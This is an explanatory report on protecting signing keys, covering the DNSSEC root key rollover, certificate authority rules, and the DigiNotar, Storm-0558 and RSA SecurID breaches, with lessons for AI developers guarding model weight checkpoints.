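Replacing a root key means changing the public key that every resolver holds. Many resolvers do this automatically under a standard called RFC 5011. When a new key appears in the root zone's list, signed by the old key, the resolver keeps checking it for 30 days before trusting it. Others get the new key through a software update or from an administrator who installs it by hand.

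Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) points out that the waiting period would force anyone trying to introduce a bogus root key to keep control of the infrastructure for over a month. The waiting period offers much less protection against a thief who has the existing KSK. The thief could use it to sign a false ZSK, and resolvers that received the forged records would accept them immediately because no new root key is needed.

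APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) gives the intended life of a KSK as about five years, but the first two each signed the root for about eight. ICANN planned the first change for October 2017 but postponed it when data suggested that many resolvers did not yet have the new key. It made the change on 11 October 2018. Four days later, it reported only minor disruption, which operators had quickly fixed, according to Domain Brief's German newsletter article *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*.

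The second change took place on 11 October 2026. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* and its list of ceremonies show how long the preparation took and what remains to be done:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 April 2024 | IANA generates KSK-2024 |
| 17 July 2024 | IANA imports it at the second site |
| 11 January 2025 | KSK-2024 appears in the root zone |
| 10 February 2025 | Resolvers that follow RFC 5011 begin to trust it |
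| 11 October 2026 | KSK-2024 starts signing in place of KSK-2017 |
| 11 January 2027 (planned) | IANA revokes KSK-2017 |
| 29 April 2027 (planned) | IANA deletes KSK-2017's private key |

ICANN could estimate in advance how many resolvers were ready because some of them report which root keys they trust. In July 2026, ICANN said that more than 95 percent of these reporting resolvers had adopted KSK-2024. The figure excluded resolvers that send no reports, which might well include old devices that nobody maintains.

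ICANN announced on 15 October that the change had finished as planned and that it was assessing reports of affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS. Domain Brief checked the root zone and found the new key's signature on the list. It also found scattered failures. One administrator reported that mail servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older could no longer look up signed domains, which left email undelivered. The owner of an ASUS router found that its firmware had only the old key. These reports are individual forum posts, which don't show how common the problem was.

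Even this orderly replacement took 21 months from the day the new key appeared in the root zone, and some machines still did not get the new key. IANA has a separate emergency plan for a stolen or lost KSK, but resolvers would still need to obtain the new key. IANA must also keep the old private key for a while after the change, because RFC 5011 requires a key's revocation to be signed with that same key.

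### What certificate authorities must do

Certificate authorities (CAs) that want browsers to trust their roots follow similar but looser rules. The *Baseline Requirements*, which CAs and browser makers agree on through the CA/Browser Forum, require a CA to write a script before generating a root key and then follow that script. A qualified auditor must watch the whole process, or the CA must film it. The auditor then reports on whether the CA followed the script and protected the key.

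A certificate authority (CA) must keep its private key in a hardware security module certified to at least level 3 of FIPS 140, or to an equivalent standard. Backing up or recovering the key requires at least two people in trusted roles, acting together in a physically secure place. The root may sign only a few kinds of certificate, mainly its own and those of intermediate CAs, and an authorised person must give a direct command each time. The CA/Browser Forum's separate network security rules require CAs to keep root systems offline or isolated from all other networks.

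A CA can let only its own employees control its root key, whereas ICANN's rules require three outsiders. The Forum also doesn't require CAs to broadcast their ceremonies. If a CA runs an intermediate key itself, it must still generate the key under the control of several people and keep it in an HSM, but no auditor has to witness the key's creation, and the CA can keep the key online to sign certificates automatically.

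### Protection against insiders and intruders, and its limits

A remote intruder cannot send commands to an HSM that is switched off in a safe. A lone insider cannot do much either, because an employee who can open a safe lacks the keys to the officers' boxes, and an officer with a key cannot enter the building unaccompanied. The published record makes it harder for a larger group to misuse the key secretly. IANA (2026) announced a sixteenth consecutive audit of its root key management without exceptions. These audits are good evidence that people follow the procedures, but they cannot show that the equipment works as its maker claims.

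Witnesses can watch an HSM generate a key, but they can't see whether its random numbers are random. If IANA's equipment had shared the flaw in Infineon's chips, every step could have gone to plan and still produced a private key that an attacker could calculate from the public key. Distributing the key to a second site would not have helped, because both sites would have held the same weak key.

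The officers also depend on the request being correct. They can confirm that it came from Verisign and that the HSM signed its contents, but they can't tell who generated a public key by looking at it. If an intruder replaced a key inside Verisign's systems before Verisign prepared the request, the officers could follow the script perfectly and still sign the intruder's key. More witnesses would not help if they all checked the same false information.

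An attacker may not need the root key. A thief with Verisign's current ZSK could forge root-zone records while the KSK stayed in its safe. The 21-day limit on signatures would restrict the damage, although an intruder at Verisign might also find the signatures already prepared for later weeks. Certificate authorities have less of this protection, because a root's signature on an intermediate is usually valid for years. An ordinary intermediate can issue a certificate for almost any website, so an intruder who can make it sign has little reason to attack the root.

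## DigiNotar: misuse of keys held in hardware

In July 2011 an intruder used the intermediate keys of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to sign at least 531 false certificates. That August, somebody used one of the certificates to impersonate Google to hundreds of thousands of people, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar kept its keys in a hardware security module (HSM), and nothing in the published investigations suggests that the intruder copied a key.

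A group of notaries founded DigiNotar in 1998. It sold website certificates that all major browsers accepted and issued certificates for Dutch government services such as vehicle registration. On 30 August 2011 it hired the security company Fox-IT to investigate a breach, and the investigators copied the disks of 265 computers. Their final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), is the fullest account of the breach.

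The intruder reached DigiNotar's signing servers over the network, which bypassed the physical security of the room that held them. To enter that room, an employee had to open one door with an electronic card, pass through a pair of interlocking doors that used a separate card system, and then place a hand on a scanner and type a PIN.

### From the web servers to the signing servers

DigiNotar had divided its network into 24 segments, with firewalls controlling the traffic between them. The web servers were in an outer segment that anyone on the internet could reach, and the office computers were in another segment. The servers that ran the CA software were in the secure innermost segment with the HSM, and had no direct connection to the internet. But the main firewall had 156 rules, many of which made exceptions for particular kinds of traffic.

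On 17 June the intruder broke into two web servers that were running an outdated version of the website software DotNetNuke with known flaws. They installed scripts that let them leave tools on the servers and collect stolen files there. A configuration file on one web server contained the password for a database in the office segment, and the firewall let the web servers connect to that database. By that afternoon the intruder was running programs on the database server.

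They then wanted to control the office machines by remote desktop, which shows one computer's screen on another, but the firewall blocked remote desktop connections between segments. By 29 June they had built tunnels to get around this. A program on the database server opened a connection to a machine in the web segment on port 443, which normally carries encrypted web traffic and which the firewall allowed. Data can flow both ways over an open connection, so the intruder could send remote desktop commands back through it to the database server. Another tunnel linked the web segment to a computer on the internet. The firewall logged 124,510 entries for one of these tunnels on 1 July alone.

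The first trace of the intruder in the secure segment dates from 01:16 that morning, when a workstation there began scanning the network. Hoogstraaten and colleagues did not examine that workstation, so they could not say how the intruder had reached the segment. Prins, the head of Fox-IT, explained in the interim report *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”* (2011) that all the CA servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single administrator's password gave access to them all. The password was weak enough for a program to guess. The intruder eventually controlled all eight CA servers.

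An independent auditor had checked DigiNotar every year against the European standard for CAs, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA. Despite these audits, DigiNotar had not fixed the weak password, the outdated web software or the lack of antivirus protection on its servers.

### How the intruder got certificates signed

DigiNotar normally had two people approve each customer's request for a certificate. An employee then sent the request to a CA server, which had the HSM sign it automatically. The human checks all took place before the request reached the CA server, so an intruder who controlled that server could skip them.

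The HSM would still use a key only after an authorised employee had inserted a smartcard and entered a PIN. DigiNotar had no records of when its staff had done this, so the investigators relied on indirect evidence from the revocation lists. A CA publishes these lists at regular intervals and signs each one with its own key. The logs on six of the eight servers showed that the software had produced signed lists automatically, which it could do only if the keys were active. While a key was active, an intruder could also use it to sign false certificates.

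DigiNotar's root key was among the keys that signed lists in this way. The intruder controlled the server that used it, and the key was active in an HSM on the same network, whereas IANA keeps its root key in a switched-off module in a safe.

DigiNotar probably left the cards in for convenience. Its software signed customers' certificates and revocation lists throughout the working week, and removing the cards would have meant calling an authorised employee each time. Hoogstraaten and colleagues did not establish exactly how staff activated the keys, or whether the system could reactivate them by itself after a restart.

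The intruder still had to learn how to use the CA software, which took eight days. Saved web pages on the servers show them searching through the software's menus. One of its programs crashed in the early hours of 2 July, probably because of their experiments, and their first attempts to sign a certificate failed that evening. They also wrote scripts in the software's own programming language, one of which contained two lists of 113 signing requests.

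At 13:05 on 10 July they obtained their first certificate, for google.com. They had 283 by midnight, and two batches of 124 on 18 and 20 July brought the known total to 531. (DigiNotar said that the last batch duplicated the one before and that it had stopped those certificates from getting out.)

The intruder could generate the key pairs for these certificates, as any applicant does. DigiNotar's own keys could therefore stay in the HSM while the intruder took certificates that worked on any server. The false google.com certificate was valid for two years, so it would have kept working long after DigiNotar removed the intruder from its network.

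The 531 certificates used only 53 names, among them Skype, Facebook, the CIA and the Tor anonymity network. 187 of the certificates imitated the names of other CAs' roots, such as "VeriSign Root CA". These would have been far more dangerous if they had let their holder issue further certificates, but none of the 333 certificates that investigators recovered allowed this.

### The link to Comodo

The intruder left a boastful message in one of the scripts that included the Persian phrase "Janam Fadaye Rahbar", roughly "I will sacrifice my soul for my leader". Investigators had found the same phrase after a breach at Comodo in March 2011, which also produced false certificates. Comodo was a much larger CA, with about a quarter of the world market according to ENISA.

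The phrase alone is weak evidence, because someone else could have copied it. But a person calling himself ComodoHacker also published a small program signed with the false google.com certificate. Only someone with the matching private key could have signed it, so he either broke into DigiNotar himself or got the key from whoever did. By choosing that name, he implied that he was also behind the Comodo breach.

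### How many people met the false certificate

A false certificate is useless until the victim's browser connects to the attacker's server. Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought the attacker had probably flooded Iranian DNS servers with forged answers, so that browsers looking up Google's address got the address of an impostor server. This would explain why the number of victims repeatedly rose and fell sharply, as the DNS servers accepted forged answers that later expired. The attacker could then read victims' email and steal their passwords or the login cookies that kept them signed in.

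DigiNotar's records show the scale of the attack. A browser may use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to check with the CA that a certificate is still valid. The first such queries about the false google.com certificate came on 30 July from an address that the intruder had also used to reach DigiNotar's web server. Large numbers of queries began on 4 August. By the evening of 29 August, DigiNotar's server had returned "good" 654,313 times, to 298,140 different IP addresses. The standard at the time required this response for any certificate the CA had not revoked, even one it had no record of issuing.

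The final report's summary places about 95% of the addresses in Iran, although its detailed chapter gives that figure for the queries instead. Prins had earlier put the share of addresses above 99%. The difference matters little, because most of the foreign addresses that the investigators sampled belonged to Tor, proxies and other services that relay traffic from elsewhere, so Iranians could have been behind many of them.

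An IP address identifies an internet connection, which a family or a whole office may share, so the number of victims could be much higher than 298,140. It could also be lower, because one person may use several addresses over a month. Some older browsers, such as Internet Explorer 6, sent no OCSP queries, so their users do not appear in the figures. ENISA added that the attackers could have blocked or faked queries. The count is good evidence that the attack was very large, but it is not a reliable measure of how many people were affected.

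### A repaired test and a warning in Chrome

DigiNotar discovered the false certificates on 19 July, nine days after the first was issued. An automatic daily test was meant to compare the certificates its servers had issued with its customer records, but the test had not been working. Once staff restored it, it found certificates with no matching customer. Prins reported that DigiNotar revoked 128 certificates that day. On 20 July staff turned on the console of a CA server, saw it issuing false certificates and shut it down. By 27 July they had revoked 332 certificates.

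At the end of July, DigiNotar believed it had the breach under control. It had not promptly told its customers or the government, and ENISA blamed this delay for much of the harm. The certificate the attacker was about to use against Google's users was not among the 332, because DigiNotar's software no longer had a record of it. Fox-IT later found the certificate's serial number in a deleted database file.

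DigiNotar could still have noticed the attack in August, when its OCSP server was receiving thousands of queries a day about a serial number that was not in its records. Hoogstraaten and colleagues later recommended that CAs watch for queries about unknown serial numbers.

On 28 August, a Gmail user in Iran warned on a Google support forum that Google Chrome had blocked Google's website because of an invalid certificate. Most other browsers would have accepted the certificate, because a browser normally accepts a certificate for any website from any CA in its trust store. ENISA counted about 600 such CAs. DigiNotar was one of them, and its signature on the false certificate was genuine.

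Chrome had an additional check called pinning. Google builds a list of its legitimate certificates into the browser, which compares any Google certificate with that list, according to *sslpocalypse part xxii*, a Securosis blog post about a later case. The false certificate failed this comparison, and a CERT security notice confirmed that pinning had protected Chrome's users.

The check worked because Google made both the website and the browser, and could put the right answer in the browser in advance. The investigators describe it only for Google's certificates, so a victim of one of the 22 false certificates for Skype might have seen no warning. (Public certificate logs, introduced later, let any website's owner look for false certificates in its name.)

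DigiNotar revoked the google.com certificate on 29 August, but first it had to create another certificate with the same serial number, because its software had no entry for the original. Within weeks browser makers had dropped DigiNotar's roots and the company was bankrupt.

### Why nobody knows the total

The CA servers stored their logs on their own disks. The intruder had full control of those servers and could have faked or deleted entries, so the logs could not reliably show whether a server had been misused. For example, the server that issued government certificates recorded no activity for eight hours on 2 July because somebody, presumably the intruder, had switched off its logging.

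The surviving records also didn't match. The logs gave the name on each certificate but not its serial number, which DigiNotar needed to revoke it. The main server the intruder used had 198 log entries for false certificates that nobody could find, and 203 serial numbers with no matching certificate. These totals are close enough to suggest that most of the entries and serial numbers belong to the same certificates. But three other servers, including the root server, had another 33 unexplained serial numbers between them, and their logs showed no false certificates. These numbers may have come from software errors, or from certificates that the intruder issued and then erased. Hoogstraaten and colleagues noted that the intruder could have backed up the records, issued certificates and then restored the backup, which would have removed all the evidence.

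The HSM could have provided a separate record, but it kept only limited logs and deleted them whenever it was turned off. The manufacturer recommended sending them to another server, which DigiNotar had not done. The firewall's logs were on a separate machine and survived. Investigators used their more than 112 million entries for June and July to trace the intruder's route through the network, but could not determine from them what the HSM had signed.

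Nobody had a complete list of the fraudulent certificates, so Fox-IT advised DigiNotar to treat every unknown certificate as revoked. From 1 September, DigiNotar's OCSP server returned "revoked" for any serial number that was not in the company's records. This protected only people whose browsers checked the server and acted on its response, and ENISA noted that many browsers did not.

### The smartcard in the vault

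The keys of one CA, which DigiNotar ran for the shop card-payment company CCV, almost certainly escaped misuse. The intruder had broken into CCV's server like the others and installed a password-cracking tool on it. But according to DigiNotar, the smartcard that activated CCV's keys stayed in a vault throughout the breach. The server's logs support this, since they show no signing activity and no automatic revocation lists during those weeks. DigiNotar had no written record of where the card had been, but Hoogstraaten and colleagues accepted its account. They ruled out only CCV's keys as a source of false certificates.

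CCV's keys had the same kind of hardware protection as the other keys at DigiNotar, and the server that used them was just as exposed, but nobody had left their smartcard in. The HSM made DigiNotar's keys hard to copy, but it could prevent an intruder from using them only while they were inactive. All of the keys had a smartcard control, but DigiNotar gave up that protection for most of them by leaving them active.

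## The Microsoft signing key stolen by Storm-0558

The group that Microsoft called Storm-0558 read Microsoft customers' email in May and June 2023. It had a copy of a signing key, so it could forge login tokens on its own machines, whereas the DigiNotar intruder had to get certificates signed inside the company's network because the keys were in hardware there. Microsoft now calls the group Antique Typhoon, according to an update to its *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023). The Cyber Safety Review Board reported that the group had been active since about 2000. Google linked it to the intruders who broke into Google and dozens of other companies in 2009 and tried to learn where companies kept the keys behind their account logins.

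The Board's March 2024 review is the fullest account of the theft. The Board spoke to 20 organisations, but most of what it learned about Microsoft's internal systems came from Microsoft.

### How a consumer key opened business mailboxes

A simplified login token for Microsoft's webmail might read "This is alice@example.org, who may read mail until 15:00, signed with key 7." The mail server looks up public key 7 in Microsoft's published list of current keys, then checks the signature and expiry time. Microsoft used bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them.

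Microsoft had two identity systems, each with its own signing keys. The older one, built more than 20 years earlier, served consumer accounts such as Hotmail addresses. The newer one, now called Entra, served businesses and governments. A token signed with a consumer key should have opened only consumer mailboxes.

Some customers wanted applications that accepted both kinds of account, so in September 2018 Microsoft began publishing both systems' keys in one list. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains that software using this list also had to check that the key belonged to the identity system responsible for the account. Microsoft documented this requirement, but the code library it gave developers for verifying signatures did not make the check automatically. When Microsoft's mail developers switched to the shared list in 2022,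 they assumed that the library checked everything and did not add the missing check.

Suppose that key 7 is a consumer key and that Alice works for the State Department. A thief with key 7 writes a token in her name and signs it. The mail server finds key 7 on the list, confirms that the signature is valid and opens her mailbox without checking whether a consumer key may sign tokens for a State Department account.

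According to the Board, this flaw let the stolen key open essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations. Microsoft doesn't know when the intruders discovered this but suggested they may have done so by trial and error. If they already had the key in 2021, as Microsoft suspects, it became far more powerful a year later without their doing anything.

Other cloud providers' designs would have limited the reach of a stolen key. Amazon's cloud service gives each customer separate keys for its users, and Oracle's requires each customer to have its own key pair. Microsoft used a single key to sign tokens for all its consumer customers.

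### A key due for retirement in March 2021

Microsoft created the stolen key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. If Microsoft had retired it then, mail servers would have rejected the forged tokens in 2023, even with the flaw in their checks.

The enterprise identity system replaced its signing keys automatically, while staff replaced the consumer system's keys by hand, infrequently. In 2021 Microsoft linked a major cloud outage to this manual process and stopped replacing the consumer keys altogether. It intended to automate the process but had not done so by the time of the intrusion.

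The pause in key rotation lasted about two years, though a short one after an outage would have been reasonable. Microsoft told the Board that unforeseen problems in strengthening the consumer system had delayed the 2016 key's removal. It had no automatic alert for the responsible teams when an old key was still active, so nothing forced them to return to the problem. Google, by contrast, had automated key rotation wherever it could after the 2009 break-in.

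By June 2023, Microsoft's identity system was no longer supposed to sign new tokens with the 2016 key. But mail servers still accepted tokens signed with it, so a thief who had the key could forge them.

### The laptop from Affirmed Networks

In April 2020 Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, a company that worked on 5G mobile networks. Microsoft believes Storm-0558 had already compromised an Affirmed engineer's laptop. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate account and let the laptop connect to its network without detecting the compromise. The intruders captured one of the engineer's login tokens and reused it to enter Microsoft's corporate network as that employee.

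This intrusion took place between April and August 2021. The intruders opened various internal documents, and Microsoft concluded that they were looking for information about how it managed its cloud and identity systems.

Microsoft thinks this break-in probably led to the theft of the key, mainly because it knows of no other intrusion into its network by the same group, but it has no direct evidence of a connection. The Board listed the failure to detect the compromised laptop among its reasons for calling Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Unlike the laptop compromise, the flawed check and the unretired key are known to have helped the intruders in 2023.

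### What the intruders read

Storm-0558 got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, US Ambassador to China Nicholas Burns, Congressman Don Bacon, four foreign government bodies and three think tanks.

The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The department identified 13 compromised accounts, some of which belonged to people preparing the Secretary of State's visit to Beijing that June. The intruders had access to some victims' mailboxes for at least six weeks. Microsoft dated the start of the intrusion to 15 May, but it relied on logs that it normally kept for only 30 days, and the Board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier.

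These are small numbers for a key that could open almost any mailbox on the service. Microsoft believes the group targeted accounts selectively to reduce the risk of detection. The key could also have forged tokens for other applications that relied on Microsoft logins, although Microsoft is confident from its logs that the group used it only for email. It is still unknown whether the group stole other keys.

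Some victims mistook Microsoft's warnings for spam and ignored them. The first warning Bacon noticed asked him to change his password, and he suspected it was fraudulent. A new password would not have kept out someone who could forge tokens.

### The State Department's alert

The State Department noticed the intrusion because it had paid for MailItemsAccessed, a detailed log of access to mailbox contents that Microsoft supplied only with its more expensive licences. The department's security team had spent three years learning to recognise unusual access. It wrote rules that compared the applications opening each mailbox with the normal pattern. One of these rules was named "Big Yellow Taxi".

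The team saw the first anomalies on 15 June 2023, and the rule produced several alerts the next day, a Friday. The activity could have been innocent, and the rule had raised false alarms before. The team rated the event as moderate but still investigated it and contacted Microsoft that day.

The alert showed that someone was reading mail in an unusual way, but not how they had got in. Microsoft at first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or compromised users' devices. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre followed Microsoft's early advice and spent two days collecting victims' devices, which turned out to be irrelevant. Only on 26 June did Microsoft discover that the intruders were using tokens signed with its own 2016 key. (The Board dates the invalidation of the key to 24 June, two days before this discovery, without explaining the order.)

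Victims who had not bought the detailed log could find out much less. Microsoft told the Commerce Department on 23 June that intruders had taken the department's data two days earlier, but later records showed access from 6 June. Microsoft switched on the detailed log for the department, but it had never collected entries for the preceding weeks.

Few if any of the other victims had the log, according to the Board, and few organisations with access to it examined it closely. Yet the US cybersecurity agency CISA imitated the attack as far as it could without the key and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in the log. The Board recommended that cloud providers give all customers logs of access to their business data at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months.

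### Forty-six hypotheses and a crash dump

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how Storm-0558 had obtained the key, including that an insider had copied it when Microsoft created it and that a powerful enough quantum computer had calculated it from the public key. Microsoft assigned teams to each hypothesis to try to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen in the same way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it did.

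On 6 September 2023, Microsoft announced that its technical investigation had concluded and published an explanation. It involved a crash dump, which is a copy of a program's memory that a computer saves when the program fails, so that engineers can find the fault. The explanation had four steps:

1. In April 2021 the system that signed consumer tokens crashed and produced a dump.
2. The system should have removed secrets from the dump, but a race condition, a bug that depends on the timing of events, left the signing key in it.
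3. Staff moved the dump out of the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the corporate network. Microsoft's scanning tools failed to notice the key.
4. Storm-0558 later took over an engineer's account that had access to the debugging environment, and probably copied the dump.

Microsoft called this the most probable way the group had acquired the key. It admitted it had no logs showing the theft, because it had not kept them long enough. But it presented the first three steps as findings, even though it had never found a dump containing the key.

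Microsoft realised soon after publication that the account was inaccurate, and told the Board so in a November 2023 interview. It did not correct the public version until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Microsoft had told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers had been judging their own risk on the assumption that Microsoft knew the cause and had fixed it.

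In the correction, Microsoft acknowledged that it had not found a dump containing the key. Microsoft also said that the race condition had affected whether a dump could leave the signing environment, not whether it could contain the key. Microsoft's rules at the time did not forbid moving a dump out, but doing so was not standard practice, although the original account had implied that it was.

The corrected account describes a route the key could have taken, without evidence that it did. Microsoft's leading hypothesis remained a broader version of this account, in which operational errors let key material leave the signing environment and the intruders reached it through the engineer's account. The evidence is circumstantial. The group was inside the corporate network in 2021 and was interested in identity systems. Microsoft also argues that it knows of no other break-in by the group, but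 this is weaker evidence because Microsoft had also failed to notice the misuse of its key.

If the key did leak in the April 2021 crash, it leaked a month after Microsoft had planned to retire it. Retiring it on schedule would have made the leaked copy useless for forging new tokens.

No later public finding has established how the key was stolen. At a congressional hearing in June 2024, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted the company's responsibility for the intrusion, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Microsoft President Testifies on Past Security Failures, Accountability Measures* (2024). In April 2025 Microsoft still referred to methods that "we suspect the actor used". BTW Media's undated article *Microsoft Storm 0558 and the signing key failure* describes the route as unknown in the public record. The Board considered losing a key by unknown means far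 more serious than losing one by known means, because the owner can't tell whether the weakness is still there.

### What Microsoft changed

In the weeks after the discovery, Microsoft replaced its other token-signing keys and updated its libraries to check a key's scope automatically. In November 2023 it announced a wider programme, the Secure Future Initiative. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft planned to move its identity signing keys into HSMs and confidential computing, and to rotate them with no possibility of human access.

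Microsoft announced in September 2024 that it had made part of this change. In a statement quoted by TechTarget, the company said that both identity systems, in its public and US government clouds, now used its HSM service to generate, store and automatically rotate their token-signing keys.

Microsoft said in its April 2025 progress report that it had moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others. In a confidential one, the hardware encrypts the memory to prevent whoever operates the underlying machine from reading it. By November 2025, Microsoft had moved about 95 percent of the machines that sign Entra tokens. It also reported that standard libraries checked more than 94 percent of Entra tokens used within Microsoft, which reduces the chance that another team will leave out a check.

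The July 2026 report is less specific about keys, at least in its published summaries. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) gives figures for login security and network isolation but none for token-signing keys. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) states that three security objectives have met their targets and three are close, but does not name them.

All these figures come from Microsoft, and most of them measure how widely it has installed a protection, not how well the protection resists attack. The Board had recommended that CISA verify each year which practices the major cloud providers had adopted and publish the results.

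The changes address the known failures. Automatic rotation should prevent another key from staying valid for years after its planned retirement. A key that stays inside an HSM cannot end up in a server's crash dump. An intruder who took over the signing service might still use it to sign false tokens, as intruders did with certificates at DigiNotar.

Microsoft's new standard for security logs, which requires teams to keep them for at least two years, is less reassuring. If Microsoft had kept its logs for exactly two years before the discovery in June 2023, they would have covered the last months of the suspected break-in, but not the crash in April 2021.

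### Old checkpoints and expired logs

An AI developer can also lose track of copies of its model weights that are worth stealing. Training software regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that a hardware failure does not destroy weeks of work. Staff may make more copies to test a model, adapt it or run it in several data centres. After releasing the finished model, the developer may no longer need many of these copies, but they stay in storage until someone deletes them.

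A thief might find an old checkpoint nearly as useful as the released model. A checkpoint saved late in training may have almost the same abilities, and one saved before the developer trained the model to refuse harmful requests could be even more useful to some thieves. Weights lose value as better models appear, but they have no expiry date.

Retiring the 2016 key would have made every copy of it useless for forging new tokens, including any copies Microsoft did not know about. Deleting one copy of a model checkpoint, however, leaves the other copies usable. A developer therefore needs an inventory of every copy, with someone responsible for each and an automatic alert when a copy is no longer needed. Microsoft had no such alert for its old keys.

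Model weights are easier to find than a private key because of their size. A key takes up a few kilobytes at most and can go unnoticed inside a much larger file, whereas the weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes or more. A search of the company's storage should find files that large, although a company that trains models will have many to sort through.

An inventory of key copies helps prevent a theft, but investigators reconstructing one also need access logs to see who read those copies. The Board recommended that cloud providers log all access to their signing keys and to the systems that hold them. It said providers should keep those logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years after it expires, and keep some especially valuable logs for ten years or more. Under that rule, Microsoft would have had records going back to 2016, because the key was still valid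 when the State Department raised the alarm.

Weights have no expiry date from which to count the two years. A developer could count from the day it deletes its last copy, but a theft might be discovered after the two years end. It would be safer to keep the access logs for as long as the weights could be worth stealing. A record of who opened which file, and when, takes up far less space than the weights. A developer that deleted the logs after 30 days would have none to consult if evidence of a theft appeared a year later.

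## Secrets stored in bulk for customers: RSA SecurID and Gemalto

The key Microsoft lost to Storm-0558 was one it had made for its own login system. RSA and Gemalto were suppliers that made millions of secrets for other organisations, then kept copies or sent them over the internet. A thief could therefore get at many of those organisations through a single supplier. In March 2011, intruders took data about login tokens from RSA. In 2010, British intelligence, working with its American counterpart, was collecting mobile phone keys in transit between SIM card makers and phone companies.

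### How a SecurID token produces a code

RSA's SecurID token fit on a keyring and showed a new number every 30 or 60 seconds. An employee logging in from home typed a username, a PIN and the number on the display. Neither the token nor the PIN was enough on its own to log in.

The token and the customer's login server each calculated the login code from a shared seed and the time. In a toy version, the seed might be 4821 and the time 10:32. The token multiplies 4821 by 1032, which gives 4,975,272, and shows the last three digits, 272. A minute later the product is 4,980,093, so the token shows 093. The server has the same seed and its own clock, so it gets the same result. Real tokens used 128-bit seeds and the AES cipher, and mixed in the token's serial number, according to *The March 2011 RSA Hack*, a set of university course slides. Nobody has a practical way to work back from the codes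 to the seed, but anyone with the seed and serial number could calculate every code the token would show.

RSA put the seeds into the tokens at the factory, and each customer's server needed copies. In a 2021 Wired article, Andy Greenberg described the central server that supplied them, known as the seed warehouse. RSA wrote the seeds to CDs for customers but also kept them in the warehouse, in case a customer's copy was damaged. RSA executives told Greenberg that an air gap separated the manufacturing network from any machine connected to the internet. But one of RSA's investigators said a single server on the internet-connected network could reach the warehouse through a firewall, and fetched a batch of seeds every 15 minutes to put on CDs.

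### From a junk folder to the seeds

The intrusion began with an email about a recruitment plan. The spam filter caught it, but at least one employee took it out of the junk folder. According to Schneier's *Details of the RSA Hack*, the security company F-Secure found that the sender had posed as a "web master" at a recruitment site and written a single line asking the recipient to open the attached file. Sam Curry, then a senior RSA executive, remembered it differently in Cybereason's podcast episode *RSA Breach*. He said the intruders had first broken into a recruitment partner that regularly exchanged spreadsheets with RSA.

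In both accounts, the attachment was a spreadsheet. It looked blank except for an X in the first cell, but it contained a hidden Flash object that exploited a flaw Adobe had not yet fixed. The exploit installed Poison Ivy, a program for controlling a computer remotely. Like the tunnels at DigiNotar, Poison Ivy opened a connection from inside the network on a port used for web traffic.

From that computer, the intruders watched network traffic and took over accounts with more privileges until they could reach the seeds. Greenberg reported that they sent requests through the one server the warehouse's firewall trusted. The logs showed thousands of requests a second instead of the expected one connection every 15 minutes. A limit on how many seeds that server could fetch would have slowed the theft, no matter who controlled the server.

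The intruders packed the data into encrypted files and sent them out by FTP, an old and common way to transfer files. RSA had a tool that was supposed to stop encrypted data from leaving, but it let these files through. According to the first episode on the breach from the podcast Malicious Life, an employee then noticed an odd stream of data and shut down production, which interrupted the transfer about halfway. Greenberg, however, wrote that the intruders appeared to have taken the whole database.

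Krebs (2011) linked one of the internet domains involved to earlier attacks that others had attributed to Chinese state hackers. Curry said there were two groups from the same country and that the second had hacked the first.

### What RSA told its customers

RSA's managers established on 16 March that intruders had taken SecurID data, and announced it the next day. EMC (2011), RSA's parent company, included the announcement in a filing with the US financial regulator. RSA said it was confident that the stolen data did not enable "a successful direct attack" on any customer, but that it could weaken SecurID as part of a broader attack. RSA did not say whether the data included seeds.

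RSA told customers to enforce strong PIN policies, check whether their help desks were giving away useful information, and warn staff about requests for their login details. These precautions make sense if token codes are no longer secret, because the PIN is then the main remaining barrier, but RSA left customers to work this out for themselves. Nearly three months later, *Breach of Trust* (Carr, 2011) was still criticising RSA's public statements on what the intruders had taken, how much, and who was affected. A blog post, *RSA Breach Fallout?* (2011), argued that such silence was dangerous because so many companies and government agencies relied on the tokens.

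RSA was right that seeds alone would not get anyone into a customer's network. The attacker also needed a username, a PIN and the serial number of the victim's token, which was one of about 40 million, according to Computerwoche's *Is it time for RSA to open up about SecurID hack?* Experts told eWeek that finding the right token would be much easier if the stolen records showed which seeds belonged to which customer. An attacker could get a PIN by phishing, perhaps with a fake email about the RSA breach.

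An attacker with the records for all 40 million tokens could work out which one an employee used, without the customer list, by installing a program on the employee's computer to record keystrokes. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so about 40 of the tokens would show the same code at the same moment. After a second login, almost certainly only one token would match both codes. The recording would also contain the username and PIN, so the attacker could then log in as that employee at any time, from anywhere.

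### Lockheed Martin, L-3 and Northrop Grumman

On 21 May 2011, intruders attacked the network of Lockheed Martin, which makes fighter aircraft for the US military. They used duplicates of SecurID tokens, according to Carr (2011) in *An Open Source Analysis Of The Lockheed Martin Network Breach*. Lockheed said nothing in public until employees began leaking the story. An anonymous source at the company said the intruders had entered through its remote access system and apparently had the tokens' seeds, serial numbers and algorithm.

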